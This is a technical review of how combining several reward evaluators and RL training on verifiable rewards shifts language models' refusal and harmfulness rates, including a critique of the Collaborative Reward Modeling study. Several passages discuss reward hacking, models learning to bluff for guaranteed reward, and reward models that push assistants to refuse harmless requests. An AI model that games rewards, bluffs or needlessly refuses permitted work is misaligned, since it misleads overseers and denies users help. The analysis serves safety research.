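A safety score often consists of many smaller scores, one for each rule, such as respecting privacy or avoiding toxic language. Some rules predict human preferences much better than others. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, looked for a cheap way to tell which. They had a large language model rate responses on ten safety rules and measured the entropy of each rule's ratings, which is high when the ratings spread evenly over the scale and low when they cluster on a few values. Rules with higher entropy agreed less often with human choices. The correlation was −0.84 on one preference dataset and −0.96 on another. ENCORE therefore gives rule $k$, with entropy $H_k$, the weight

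$$w_k = \frac{e^{-H_k/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{-H_j/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ controls how strongly entropy counts. At the default value of 2, a rule with one more unit of entropy gets about 61 per cent of the weight.

The pattern is empirical and rests on ten rules. A rule can have high entropy and still be informative. On a dataset with equal numbers of preferred and rejected responses, a perfect rule that gave every preferred response 1 and every rejected one 0 would have the highest entropy possible on a two-point scale. The paper's theorem covers rules that fail to rate better responses higher, which is different from spreading ratings evenly.

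On the safety part of RewardBench, ENCORE ranked 88.5 per cent of pairs correctly, compared with 85.5 per cent for equal weights on the same rules. Most of that gain came from prompts that a model should not answer. On harmless prompts that only look dangerous, accuracy rose from 70.4 to 72.4 per cent, so the reward model still scored a refusal above a proper answer in more than a quarter of pairs. A reward model with a single overall score, trained on the same preference data, ranked only 13.6 per cent of pairs correctly on these harmless prompts, but 99.3 per cent on the matching prompts that called for refusal. Training a policy on that model would strongly reward refusing harmless requests. Splitting safety into rules seems to help much more than weighting the rules by entropy, but Li and colleagues did not train an assistant with these reward models.

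## Theory: when rewarding correctness changes refusals

The aggregation rule determines each response's score, but not how training on those scores changes refusals. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) analyzes this effect for an idealized policy that reaches the exact optimum of a KL-penalized reward. In its analysis, safety changes only if safe and unsafe responses tend to earn different rewards. The theory is therefore useful for checking a multi-evaluator reward before training, but it supports weaker conclusions about real models than the paper draws.

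### The optimal policy and its safety

Cho and colleagues treat writing a response as two steps. Given a prompt $x$, the model first picks a path $r$, the overall course of the response, and then writes the tokens. Each path has a fixed chance $g(r)$ of earning the reward and a fixed chance $s(r)$ of being safe, so training can change only how often the model takes each path. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the best possible policy is

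$$p^*(r \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(r \mid x)\, e^{g(r)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

To get $p^*$, we multiply each path's original probability by a weight, $w(r) = e^{g(r)/\beta}$, and divide by $Z(x)$, the mean weight under the reference model, so that the results add up to 1. This policy is optimal because, for any candidate policy $q$, the objective on that prompt equals $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\text{KL}(q \,\|\, p^*)$. The first term does not depend on $q$, and the KL term is zero only when $q = p^*$.

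This reweighting result is older than RLVR. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) presented it as a form of Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. The derivation doesn't require the reward to come from a program that checks answers, so the result applies equally to a preference model or a weighted sum of several evaluators.

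Cho and colleagues then apply the weights to safety. The average safety of the new policy is the reference model's mean of $s \cdot w$ divided by its mean of $w$. Subtracting the original average gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[s] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[s] = \frac{\text{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(s, w)}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[w]}$$

They state this as an upper bound on the size of the change, but their proof shows an exact equality. If safety and reward are independent under the reference model, or if every response to a prompt earns the same reward, the covariance is zero and safety doesn't change.

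When safety and reward are not independent, they offer a worst-case bound:

$$\left|\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[s] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[s]\right| \le \sqrt{\chi^2(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}, \qquad \chi^2 = \sum_r p_{\text{ref}}(r)\left(\frac{p^*(r)}{p_{\text{ref}}(r)} - 1\right)^2$$

The chi-squared divergence measures how far the two policies differ, and it grows quickly when a rare path becomes common.

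### An invented example

Suppose a model refuses the scam request 90 per cent of the time and complies otherwise. Its reward includes a format evaluator and an evaluator for step-by-step work, which together give a refusal 0.2 and a compliant answer 0.5, because a short refusal has few steps to reward. These numbers are invented. With $\beta = 0.1$, the weights are $e^2 \approx 7.4$ for a refusal and $e^5 \approx 148.4$ for compliance, so the new refusal rate is

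$$\frac{0.9 \times 7.4}{0.9 \times 7.4 + 0.1 \times 148.4} \approx 0.31$$

The refusal rate falls from 90 to about 31 per cent, although neither evaluator measures safety. If a safety evaluator adds 0.3 to every refusal, refusals and other responses both score 0.5, so the weights cancel and the refusal rate returns to 90 per cent.

The covariance formula gives the same fall of 0.59. The chi-squared bound is 1.97, which is uninformative because a probability cannot change by more than 1. A slightly more careful proof multiplies this bound by the standard deviation of safety under the reference model, which is 0.3 here. The bound then becomes 0.59, equal to the true change. But calculating the chi-squared divergence requires the trained policy's probabilities, and a developer who already has the trained policy can measure how often it refuses.

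### What each evaluator adds

When a prompt has only two kinds of response, the effect of several evaluators is easy to write down:

$$\text{new odds of refusal} = \text{old odds} \times \exp\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_k \Delta_k\right)$$

Here $\Delta_k$ is evaluator $k$'s weighted score for a refusal minus its weighted score for compliance. With $\beta = 0.1$, an evaluator whose weighted score is 0.1 lower for refusal than for compliance cuts the odds of refusal by almost two-thirds. Three such evaluators together reduce a refusal rate of 90 per cent to 31 per cent.

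Evaluators for structure, length or similarity to a reference answer therefore need checking as much as the correctness check does, and perhaps more. An answer checker cannot score a scam message without a known answer to compare it with, whereas a format or length evaluator can score any response. The safety evaluator also needs checking on harmless prompts. If it also adds 0.3 to the reward for refusing harmless requests, and no other evaluator offsets this, an over-refusal rate of 5 per cent rises to 51 per cent.

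Comparing the average scores of refusals and harmful answers can fail to show that training will reduce refusals. Suppose, in another invented case, that a model refuses a harmful request 80 per cent of the time, gives a sloppy harmful answer 19 per cent of the time and gives a polished one 1 per cent of the time. An evaluator scores these 0.5, 0 and 1. Refusals average 0.5 and harmful answers only 0.05, so reward is positively correlated with safety. Yet with $\beta = 0.1$ the optimal policy refuses only 35 per cent of the time, because it weights the polished answer about 150 times as heavily as a refusal. A developer would need to look at the highest-scoring harmful answers, which may be too rare to appear in a small sample.

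*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on this kind of failure. Hacking occurs when a reward correlates with the true goal under a base policy, but optimizing that reward leaves the true goal worse off than under the base policy. The paper recommends penalizing chi-squared divergence from the base policy instead of KL divergence. The optimal policy then changes each response's probability, relative to the base policy, linearly with its reward rather than exponentially, as long as no probability reaches zero. Under that penalty, a positive correlation between reward and safety would be enough to make the policy safer. In experiments that included RLHF and simulated control problems such as traffic, chi-squared regularization often achieved more of the true goal than KL did.

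### The optimum under GRPO

The exponential formula assumes that training uses the raw rewards, but GRPO divides them by their standard deviation. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) derives the policies that GRPO would leave unchanged, ignoring clipping. It also finds that the gradient of GRPO's KL term matches that of the reverse divergence, $\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$. With two possible answers and fixed scores, the resulting policy depends on which answer scores higher but not on the size of the gap.

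For the scam example, their formula for very large groups gives a refusal rate of 0.8 per cent instead of 31. With groups of two it gives about 9 per cent. The table shows the rate, in per cent, as the safety evaluator's bonus for refusing varies:

| Bonus for refusing | Exponential formula, $\beta = 0.1$ | Exponential formula, $\beta = 0.001$ | GRPO with very large groups, $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
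| 0 | 31 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0.29 | 89 | 0.04 | 0.8 |
| 0.30 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 0.31 | 91 | over 99.9 | over 99.9 |

With GRPO or a very weak penalty, raising the safety evaluator's bonus slightly past a threshold takes the model from almost never refusing to refusing nearly every time. Noise in the scores would make this change more gradual, because the usually lower-scoring kind of response would sometimes score higher.

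Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, analysed GRPO with an exact KL penalty and rewards of 0 or 1. The exponential form still holds, but dividing by the standard deviation weakens the penalty further when one outcome is rare. In the scam example, this would leave almost no refusals. Mroueh also proves that the probability of earning the reward settles above its starting value, which is desirable when the reward is for correct answers but not when the evaluators favour compliance with a harmful request.

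### Paths that change during training

The theory assumes that each path's success and safety stay fixed. This is nearly true by definition if a path is a complete response, but there are far too many complete responses to estimate their weights. If a path is a broader category, such as "refuse" or "comply", training can change what the model writes within it. For example, reasoning training might make compliant answers to the scam request more convincing, which would increase harm even if the refusal rate stayed the same.

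In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) show how much this can matter. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles that ask whether a conclusion follows from given rules. When it didn't follow, the model could bluff by saying that it did, which earned a guaranteed reward, or give the honest verdict with supporting work. One version of the training rewarded the honest verdict only if a checker accepted the work. The other rewarded it at random, at the untrained model's pass rate. The expected rewards were the same at the start, so a theory with two fixed paths predicts the same result for both versions.

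When honesty initially brought an average reward 5 per cent lower than bluffing, honesty dipped and then recovered in all four runs with the checker, ending at 68 to 85 per cent, while all four runs with random rewards collapsed into bluffing. Training with the checker had improved the model's supporting work, raising its pass rate from 77 per cent to 86 or 87, until honesty brought the higher reward.

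In another experiment, the model could decline to answer grade-school mathematics problems. A correct answer scored 1, "I don't know" scored 0, and a wrong answer incurred a penalty. For a model that is right 70 per cent of the time, answering scores better on average than declining only if the penalty is below about 2.3. In training, the model kept answering with a penalty of about 3, but with a penalty of about 9 it answered at most 3 per cent of the problems. The correctness reward itself led the model to decline harmless questions.

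### Training on some prompts and testing on others

The theory's most serious limitation is that it treats each prompt separately. Cho and colleagues argue that a well-designed verifiable reward is zero outside its target tasks and therefore independent of safety. This argument holds if harmful prompts are in the training set and every response to them earns zero, because the KL penalty then keeps the policy from changing on those prompts. But RLVR usually leaves harmful prompts out, so neither the reward nor the penalty applies to them. Two policies that solve the training problems equally well and differ only on the scam request have the same objective value. The theorem therefore does not determine the refusal rate, which stays at 90 per cent only if training happens not to change the network's responses to untrained prompts.

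Networks do not always leave them alone, because all prompts share the same weights. Bottman and Oblomkov give a first-order formula for how one training step changes the log-odds $z_j$ of a verdict on prompt $j$:

$$\Delta z_j \approx \eta \sum_i P_i \,\langle \nabla z_i, \nabla z_j \rangle$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $P_i$ is how strongly training prompt $i$ pushes the model toward that verdict. The inner product measures how much the two prompts' gradients overlap. One run trained a coding model to find bugs using only buggy programs. Within 30 steps, the share of correct programs that it called correct fell from 80 per cent to zero. Correct and buggy programs came with the same question and format, so their gradients overlapped heavily. The overlap between mathematics problems and harmful requests could be much smaller, but the experiments did not measure it.

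*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee et al., 2026) proves that training updates can start almost perpendicular to the directions in weight space that affect safety and still curve into them, so a small initial overlap may not be enough to preserve safety. Under its conditions, the loss of safety, defined as a KL divergence measured on safety prompts, grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time early in training. The paper calls this "structurally inevitable", but it follows only if the training objective curves toward the safety-sensitive directions, and the researchers found that calculating this curvature required too much computation for language models.

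In their supervised fine-tuning experiments, harmfulness rose on every dataset, including one of 100 random grade-school mathematics problems, though it rose much less on benign data than on harmful data. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) describes a similar test with 100 benign examples. In one set-up, choosing the examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety lowered the attack success rate from 83 to 54 per cent, still a large loss of refusals. Ordinary drift was enough to cause the damage, and gradient conflict made it worse.

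*RL's Razor* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning matches supervised fine-tuning on a new task while losing less performance on earlier ones, because training on the model's own responses favours solutions close to the original policy. KL divergence from the original policy, measured on the new task, predicted the losses on earlier tasks, with an $R^2$ of 0.96 according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A relationship that strong would make divergence on mathematics problems a useful warning sign of changes in refusals. But *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 between the two across its models and datasets, which corresponds to an $R^2$ of about 0.27. It also notes that much of the evidence for the stronger relationship came from synthetic tasks.

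### Unfinished training and weak penalties

A real network may stop far from the optimum, even on the training prompts. The exponential formula describes only the target distribution, and Korbak and colleagues treat reaching that target as a separate problem. Behaviour also need not move steadily toward its final state. In Bottman and Oblomkov's runs where the reward moderately favoured honest bug reports, the coding models almost stopped reporting bugs at first and were still recovering when training ended. A refusal rate measured partway through a run could likewise be a poor guide to the final rate.

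The strength of the KL penalty also matters. Cho and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.0001 for their 7-billion-parameter model and 0.001 for their 32-billion-parameter one. With a reward of 1 for success, the smaller value gives a path that always succeeds $e^{10{,}000}$ times the weight of one that always fails. At the optimum, a penalty this weak offers almost no protection against an evaluator that favours unsafe answers. The small safety changes in their experiments are therefore more likely to result from the absence of harmful prompts in training, or from stopping well short of the optimum, than from the penalty.

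*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves that any policy $q$ falls short of the best objective value by exactly $\beta\,\text{KL}(q \,\|\, p^*)$, where $p^*$ is the optimal policy and $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty. With a penalty as weak as $\beta = 0.001$, a policy 10 units of KL divergence from the optimum loses only 0.01 in the objective, so policies with very different refusal rates can score almost equally well.

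Without a KL penalty, the best policy gives only the highest-scoring responses. This applies to *DAPO* (2025), the *UloRL* (2025) recipe for very long outputs and NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade models. In the scam example, refusals disappear without the safety evaluator. With the 0.3 bonus, refusing and complying score the same, so any refusal rate from 0 to 100 per cent is equally good and the bonus no longer restores the original 90 per cent.

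In practice, the effect of removing the penalty varies. In *APO* (2025), a study of models that handle images and text, reasoning improved faster at first without the penalty but later declined, and general benchmark scores were lower throughout. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that removing the penalty could easily make training collapse, and that a $\beta$ of 0.0001 prevented this. So a penalty too weak to matter much at the optimum can apparently still stabilize training.

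A strong KL penalty is not always safer, because it pulls the policy toward the reference model's unsafe answers as well as its refusals. Chen and colleagues therefore apply the penalty only to benign prompts when they train reasoning models for safety. This limits refusals of harmless requests while letting the model move away from its original answers to harmful requests.

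## The direct experiment: the Collaborative Reward Modeling study

The most direct evidence would come from an experiment that rewards reasoning with several evaluators and then checks conversation and safety. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report such an experiment in *Multi-Agent Collaborative Reward Design for Enhancing Reasoning in Reinforcement Learning* (first version November 2025, fourth version January 2026). They call their approach Collaborative Reward Modeling (CRM) and its implementation a multi-agent reward model (MARM). They state that CRM improves reasoning "while maintaining or improving dialogue quality and safety". Their model scored much higher on grade-school mathematics, but their tests could not show whether its conversation or refusals got worse.

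### Four agents and one reward

CRM replaces a single reward model with a team of evaluators, which the researchers call agents. The Quality Assessor judges whether a response's intermediate steps are accurate and coherent. The Data Optimizer scores efficiency and diversity, and penalizes redundant reasoning. The Data Analyzer monitors reward statistics to keep training from collapsing. The Data Synthesizer adds altered examples and outside knowledge, so it seems to change the training material as well as the scoring. Yang and colleagues do not name the models behind these agents.

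The main reward is a weighted sum:

$$r = w_1 r_{\text{accuracy}} + w_2 r_{\text{similarity}} + w_3 r_{\text{format}} + w_4 r_{\text{steps}} - w_5 r_{\text{repetition}}$$

For the pencil problem, a program determines the accuracy score by checking whether the final answer is mathematically equal to 25. The similarity score is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which a small sentence encoder produces from the response and a reference answer. The format score rewards the model for putting its reasoning and its answer between the required tags, the steps score rewards organized explanations in several steps, and the last term penalizes repeated phrases. Similarity is probably a weak guide to correctness, because a response that ends in 24 instead of 25 would have almost the same vector.

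Yang and colleagues then combine this sum with further rewards for correct steps and for agreement among the agents. They describe the combining function as non-linear but don't specify it or give the five weights. Elsewhere in the paper, the reward instead consists of a ranker's preference score, a similarity score and one score for each agent. A reader therefore can't work out how much lost accuracy neat formatting could offset in the reward.

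None of the four agents or the terms in the formula scores safety, although Yang and colleagues cite conflicts between factuality, helpfulness and safety as a reason to use several evaluators. The training prompts are mathematics problems, so they include no harmful requests, such as one for a scam message. If the model still refused such requests after training, it was because training on mathematics didn't change that behavior, since no evaluator rewarded refusals. The experiment can test for side effects of a multi-evaluator reward, but it can't show that adding evaluators keeps a model safe.

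### The runs and their scores

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, an Alibaba chat model with about 494 million parameters, tiny by current standards. They used 3,800 training problems from the NuminaMath-TIR dataset. The two-agent version has the Data Analyzer and the Data Optimizer, the three-agent version adds the Quality Assessor, and the four-agent version adds the Data Synthesizer. Each comes in a "rerank" variant, which presumably relies on the ranker, and an "emb" variant, which presumably relies on embedding similarity.

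The Collaborative Reward Modeling study does not make clear which algorithm it used. Its description of the experiments names GRPO, but its description of the method includes a value model, which is part of PPO but not GRPO. The difference matters because GRPO's normalization changes the effect of adding rewards together.

The table gives all the published scores as percentages. The first four columns are categories of RewardBench, which tests whether a model ranks the better of two prewritten responses above the other.

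| Training | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Math | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3 | 56.1 | 56.1 | 59.8 | 13.9 | 0.08 |
| Baseline (labelled "MARM") | 19.0 | 55.7 | 55.3 | 65.9 | 14.9 | 19.64 |
| Two agents, ranker | 18.2 | 54.5 | 56.6 | 42.3 | 13.6 | 22.16 |
| Two agents, embeddings | 19.8 | 56.1 | 53.6 | 56.7 | 13.1 | 22.33 |
| Three agents, ranker | 19.0 | 56.7 | 53.8 | 39.8 | 14.3 | 22.87 |
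| Three agents, embeddings | 19.9 | 53.2 | 57.0 | 63.7 | 14.1 | 23.15 |
| Four agents, ranker | 18.2 | 56.8 | 52.7 | 61.0 | 19.2 | 29.87 |
| Four agents, embeddings | 17.9 | 55.7 | 57.3 | 57.8 | 15.2 | 27.60 |

Yang and colleagues label the baseline row "MARM" but do not define it or list its rewards. Its scores are the same under two, three and four agents, so it can't depend on the number of agents. It is probably plain GRPO training without the agents' contributions.

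The paper's written analysis also does not match its table. According to the text, adding a third agent raised the ranker variant's Reasoning score from 63.9 to 68.9 per cent, but in the table the score fell from 42.3 to 39.8. The text reports 69.0 per cent on Reasoning and 27.60 per cent on GSM8K for the four-agent ranker variant. The table lists 61.0 and 29.87, and 27.60 is the embedding variant's GSM8K score. The text also describes the ranker as consistently ahead of the other variants, but the embedding variant did slightly better on GSM8K with two agents and with three. Perhaps the text describes an older set of runs.

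### Why the GSM8K gain is hard to interpret

The untrained model's 0.08 per cent on GSM8K is one correct answer out of 1,319 test problems. The number of problems is given in *qwen05b gsm8k sft instruct*, the description of a fine-tuned version of the same Qwen model. The score can't be a fair measure of the untrained model's arithmetic, since the same model scored 13.9 per cent on Math, which should be harder. It probably solved many problems but did not present the answers in a form the grading program could read.

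This kind of failure is easy to produce. *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which Nemotron-Mini-4B correctly worked out an answer of 18 dollars but ended with a malformed "1}", which the grader read as 1. After GRPO training the model ended with a clean 18, so its answer was marked correct even though its arithmetic had not improved. For *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), the researchers took the simple precaution of checking, before any training, that their model could often produce answers in the right format, even if the answers were wrong. Yang and colleagues report no such check, and their reward gives direct credit for correct formatting.

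The comparison with the trained baseline is more useful. The four-agent ranker variant solved 394 problems and the baseline solved 259, a gain of 10.2 percentage points with a standard error of about 1.7. The choice of test problems can't explain a difference that large. Better formatting could account for part of it, and so could luck in training, because Yang and colleagues report no repeated runs.

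About two-thirds of the 10.2-point gain came with the fourth agent, the Data Synthesizer. If that agent supplies new training examples, the improvement may come from the examples rather than from the extra evaluator. Yadav, Yadav and Goyal (2026) dealt with a similar problem in *Limits of Difficulty Scaling*. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model did better after training on easy problems alone, but leaving out the hard problems had also made the training set smaller. They trained a control on a random subset of the same size, and it did worse, which ruled out size as the explanation. The equivalent control here would be a model trained on the Data Synthesizer's examples with only an answer checker as its reward.

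Even the step from three agents to four is uncertain, because the GSM8K scores don't all seem to come from the same procedure. The scores for the untrained model, the baseline and both four-agent variants each match a whole number of correct answers out of 1,319, but the four scores for two and three agents don't. One of those is 22.16 per cent, while 292 correct answers would give 22.14 and 293 would give 22.21. The four scores may be averages or come from a different set of problems.

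For comparison, the fine-tuned Qwen model mentioned above solved 36.2 per cent of the test problems after learning to imitate GSM8K's 7,473 worked training solutions. It had an advantage, because it trained on the same kind of problem as the test. Still, the best CRM result is well within what a model of this size can reach with ordinary training.

On RewardBench's Reasoning category, the four-agent variants scored 4.9 and 8.1 points below the baseline, or about 2.5 and 4 standard errors. This is the clearest loss in the four-agent results. It is compatible with the GSM8K gain because the category tests different skills. It has 447 pairs of mathematics solutions and 984 pairs of programs, and the two programs in a pair often differ by only a token or two. A model can get worse at spotting bugs in someone else's code even as it gets better at writing out arithmetic. But the loss weakens the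 claim that CRM raised all reasoning scores.

### What the Chat and Safety scores measure

Yang and colleagues say they introduce RewardBench, but *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) had presented a benchmark with the same name and the same four categories twenty months earlier. Yang and colleagues do not cite that paper, and they also use the name for their own evaluators and trained variants. Their scores presumably come from the 2024 benchmark.

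RewardBench can score a model in three ways. A dedicated reward model outputs a number for each response. A model trained with DPO gets an implicit reward, based on how much more probable it makes a response than its reference model does. The third way is to ask the model which response is better. Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct writes text and has no numerical output for rewards, so Yang and colleagues must have used its probabilities or asked it for a verdict, but they do not specify which.

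Scoring a model with or without its reference model can change its Chat and Safety scores far more than CRM training did. When Lambert and colleagues scored Qwen1.5-7B-Chat without its reference model, its Chat score rose by 35.8 points and its Safety score fell by 27.9. No Chat or Safety score in the CRM table differs from the baseline by more than 3 points.

Every version of the CRM model got between 17.9 and 19.9 per cent of the Chat pairs right, whereas guessing would get half. With 358 pairs, these scores are far too low to be due to chance, so either the model or the scoring method systematically favours the worse response. Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, an earlier model of similar size, also fell below 50 per cent when Lambert and colleagues scored it as a DPO model, at 35.5 per cent. Such scores are a poor measure of how well a model converses, so their stability is not evidence that conversation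 stayed good. The test also cannot detect a loss of fluency, because other models wrote all the responses.

In the study's defence, Lambert and colleagues do suggest RewardBench as a quick check on a model's safety behaviour, especially for models trained with DPO. A model that assigns a higher probability to a refusal than to a harmful answer may well be more likely to refuse. But the benchmark's main purpose is to predict the results of further training, and they left open whether its scores do so. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) observe in the follow-up, *RewardBench 2*, that better evaluation has not brought matching gains in reward models' performance on downstream tasks. The scores have even less support as a measure of an assistant's own replies.

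The Safety score also mixes two goals. In 490 of the 740 pairs, the better response is a refusal or another harmless reply to a prompt that calls for caution. In the other 250, it is a proper answer to a harmless question. A gain of about 20 points on the second group would offset a 10-point loss on the first. UltraRM-13b, a reward model, scored 54.3 per cent on Safety, close to the CRM models. It preferred the proper answer for 94.8 per cent of the harmless questions, but the refusal for only 18 per cent of the dangerous requests. Yang and colleagues do not give separate scores for the two groups, so their models could have a similar imbalance.

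Always choosing the refusal would get 66 per cent of the 740 pairs right, more than any version of the CRM model did. The averages Lambert and colleagues published for RewardBench match their subset scores only if the weights of two subsets are swapped, so that the 154 prompts a model should refuse count as 250 and the 250 it should answer count as 154. If Yang and colleagues used the same code, needless refusals would lower the score even less, and always choosing the refusal would score 79 per cent.

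### The smallest loss the test could detect

Suppose, for the sake of argument, that the RewardBench scores did measure conversation and safety. It would still matter how large a loss they could reveal. For a score $p$ on $n$ pairs, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.553 \times 0.447}{740}} \approx 0.018$$

for the baseline's Safety score, or 1.8 percentage points. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 2.6 points if the two sets of judgements are independent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a loss at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the true loss must be about 2.8 times that, or 7.2 points. The same calculation for each category gives, in per cent and percentage points:

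| Category | Pairs | Baseline | Four agents, ranker | Four agents, embeddings | Standard error of baseline | Smallest loss likely to show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | 19.0 | 18.2 | 17.9 | 2.1 | 8.2 |
| Chat Hard | 456 | 55.7 | 56.8 | 55.7 | 2.3 | 9.2 |
| Safety | 740 | 55.3 | 52.7 | 57.3 | 1.8 | 7.2 |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | 65.9 | 61.0 | 57.8 | 1.4 | 5.4 |

The Reasoning figures take into account that RewardBench weights mathematics and code equally. A loss of 8.2 points on Chat would mean that the model misjudged over 40 per cent of the pairs it had been getting right.

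The ranker variant's Safety score fell by 2.6 points, which is one standard error. The 95 per cent interval for the change runs from a loss of about 7.7 points to a gain of about 2.5. The embedding variant's score rose by 2.0 points, which is also consistent with chance. Neither result supports a claim of harm, but a real loss of 5 points would usually have gone undetected.

Every version judged the same pairs, so a paired analysis could be more sensitive. Its uncertainty would depend on how often two versions disagree. The ranker variant's score fell by 19 pairs out of 740. If it disagreed with the baseline on no more than 93 pairs, about one in eight, that fall would be statistically significant. Two versions of the same small model could easily agree that often. Yang and colleagues could settle this by publishing each version's judgement on every pair.

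The six agent runs average 55.2 per cent on Safety, almost exactly the baseline's score and 0.9 points below the untrained model's, with no trend as the number of agents grows. A large shift in Safety common to all the versions is therefore unlikely, at least in how they rank these responses. The Reasoning scores are less reassuring about the stability of individual runs. The ranker variant scored 42.3 per cent with two agents, 39.8 with three and 61.0 with four. Without repeated runs, nobody can tell how much of that swing comes from the agents and how much from chance.

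### A test that could support the claim

In the study, a grader accepted more GSM8K answers from one run with four agents than from one baseline run. Researchers would have to examine what the models write to show that dialogue quality and safety did not decline.

The researchers would need a model that reliably refuses harmful requests before training, because the refusal rate of one that seldom refuses can't fall much. They would compare three versions of it: one without reinforcement learning, one trained with GRPO on an answer checker alone, and one trained with the four-agent reward. Both trained versions should use the same problems, including any that the Data Synthesizer adds, for the same number of steps and with the same KL penalty. Without the single-evaluator version, the researchers could not separate losses caused by the extra evaluators from losses caused by training on mathematics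 at all. A brief round of SFT on the answer format, before creating the three versions, would keep differences in formatting from affecting the accuracy comparison. Yadav and colleagues similarly measured GRPO's gains relative to the model after SFT.

Each version would then answer harmful requests, harmless requests that look dangerous, and everyday questions. A refusal classifier and a harm classifier would grade the answers to the harmful requests, and the refusal classifier would also count needless refusals of the harmless ones. For the everyday questions, judges would compare answers without knowing which version produced them, and the researchers would also report average answer length. They should run every prompt both with and without the training instruction to reason between tags, since it could change how a model responds to a scam request.

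The number of harmful prompts needed depends on the smallest drop in the refusal rate that matters. If that is 3 percentage points and the two versions behave differently on 10 per cent of the prompts, about 690 prompts would give an 80 per cent chance of ruling out such a drop when none exists, using a one-sided 5 per cent test. If the versions' answers were independent and each refused 80 per cent of the time, the test would need about 2,200 prompts. The number of harmless prompts needs a separate calculation.

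More prompts do not reduce the variation between training runs. If refusal rates vary across random seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between versions has a standard error of 1.3 points with five runs of each, which is slightly too large for a 3-point margin. Ten runs of each would reduce it to 0.9. *How Low Can You Go* (2026), which compares GRPO with another training method, pairs runs by seed and reports the average gap with its standard error. In one comparison on GSM8K, the gap was 0.0 ± 0.3 points with four sampled answers per problem and 0.9 ± 0.7 with a single deterministic answer. Refusal tests could use the same format, with several sampled answers to each prompt.

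## Experiments that train for correct reasoning alone

Before blaming an added evaluator for a drop in refusals, a developer needs to know how much refusals change when training rewards only correct answers and includes no prompts resembling the scam request. Two of the main papers on this seem to disagree. Cho and colleagues report that training on verifiable rewards leaves safety intact, while *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that reasoning training makes models far more harmful. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how the models were trained.

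### Verifiable rewards compared with imitation

Cho and colleagues compared eight reasoning models with the Qwen2.5 models they were built from. Six had gone through RLVR on mathematics or code. The researchers trained three of these and took the other three from public releases. The remaining two models, OpenThinker-32B and s1.1-32B, had learned by SFT to imitate a stronger model's reasoning traces, which are its written-out working.

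Each model answered 1,418 prompts: 1,000 from the BeaverTails collection, 178 asking for hate speech, 100 about physical danger, 100 harmful questions and 40 on polarizing topics such as immigration. The HarmBench classifier labeled each response as harmful or not, and a second model scored its harm from 0 to 4. Across all prompts and models, the share of harmful responses fell by 3.2 percentage points after RLVR and rose by 24.75 points after SFT. Cho and colleagues conclude that RLVR maintains safety guardrails, as their covariance bound predicts for rewards unrelated to safety.

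The results for individual models are less reassuring. The table shows the percentage of responses that were harmful, and the columns for all prompts weight each prompt set by its size.

| Starting model | Training | BeaverTails, before | BeaverTails, after | All prompts, before | All prompts, after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | RLVR, mathematics | 26.1 | 28.2 | 26.0 | 28.6 | +2.6 |
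| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR, mathematics (GRPO) | 62.6 | 52.6 | 59.8 | 51.0 | −8.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR, mathematics (REINFORCE++) | 62.6 | 38.0 | 59.8 | 39.4 | −20.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR, code | 14.3 | 14.9 | 14.5 | 15.2 | +0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR, mathematics | 14.3 | 17.1 | 14.5 | 16.9 | +2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RLVR, mathematics | 9.9 | 15.7 | 9.8 | 13.8 | +4.0 |
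| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (OpenThinker) | 9.9 | 27.5 | 9.8 | 25.0 | +15.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (s1.1) | 9.9 | 50.3 | 9.8 | 44.1 | +34.3 |

Four of the six RLVR runs increased the harmful rate, by 2.4 points on average. The pooled change is negative only because of the two runs that started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a specialized model that had few refusals to lose because it already gave harmful responses to 60 per cent of the prompts before RLVR. The three runs that started from an instruction-tuned assistant are a better test of whether RLVR reduces refusals. The harmful rate rose in all three, by an average of 2.3 points, or about 2.7 standard errors if the responses are independent samples.

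The clearest rise is in the 32-billion-parameter model, whose rate of harmful responses on BeaverTails went from 9.9 to 15.7 per cent. That is almost four standard errors on the same assumption, too large to be explained by picking the worst of 30 comparisons. Its mean harm score on those prompts also rose, from 1.09 to 1.35. On the other four sets combined, it gave about 40 harmful responses before training and 39 after, so the damage may be limited to some kinds of request.

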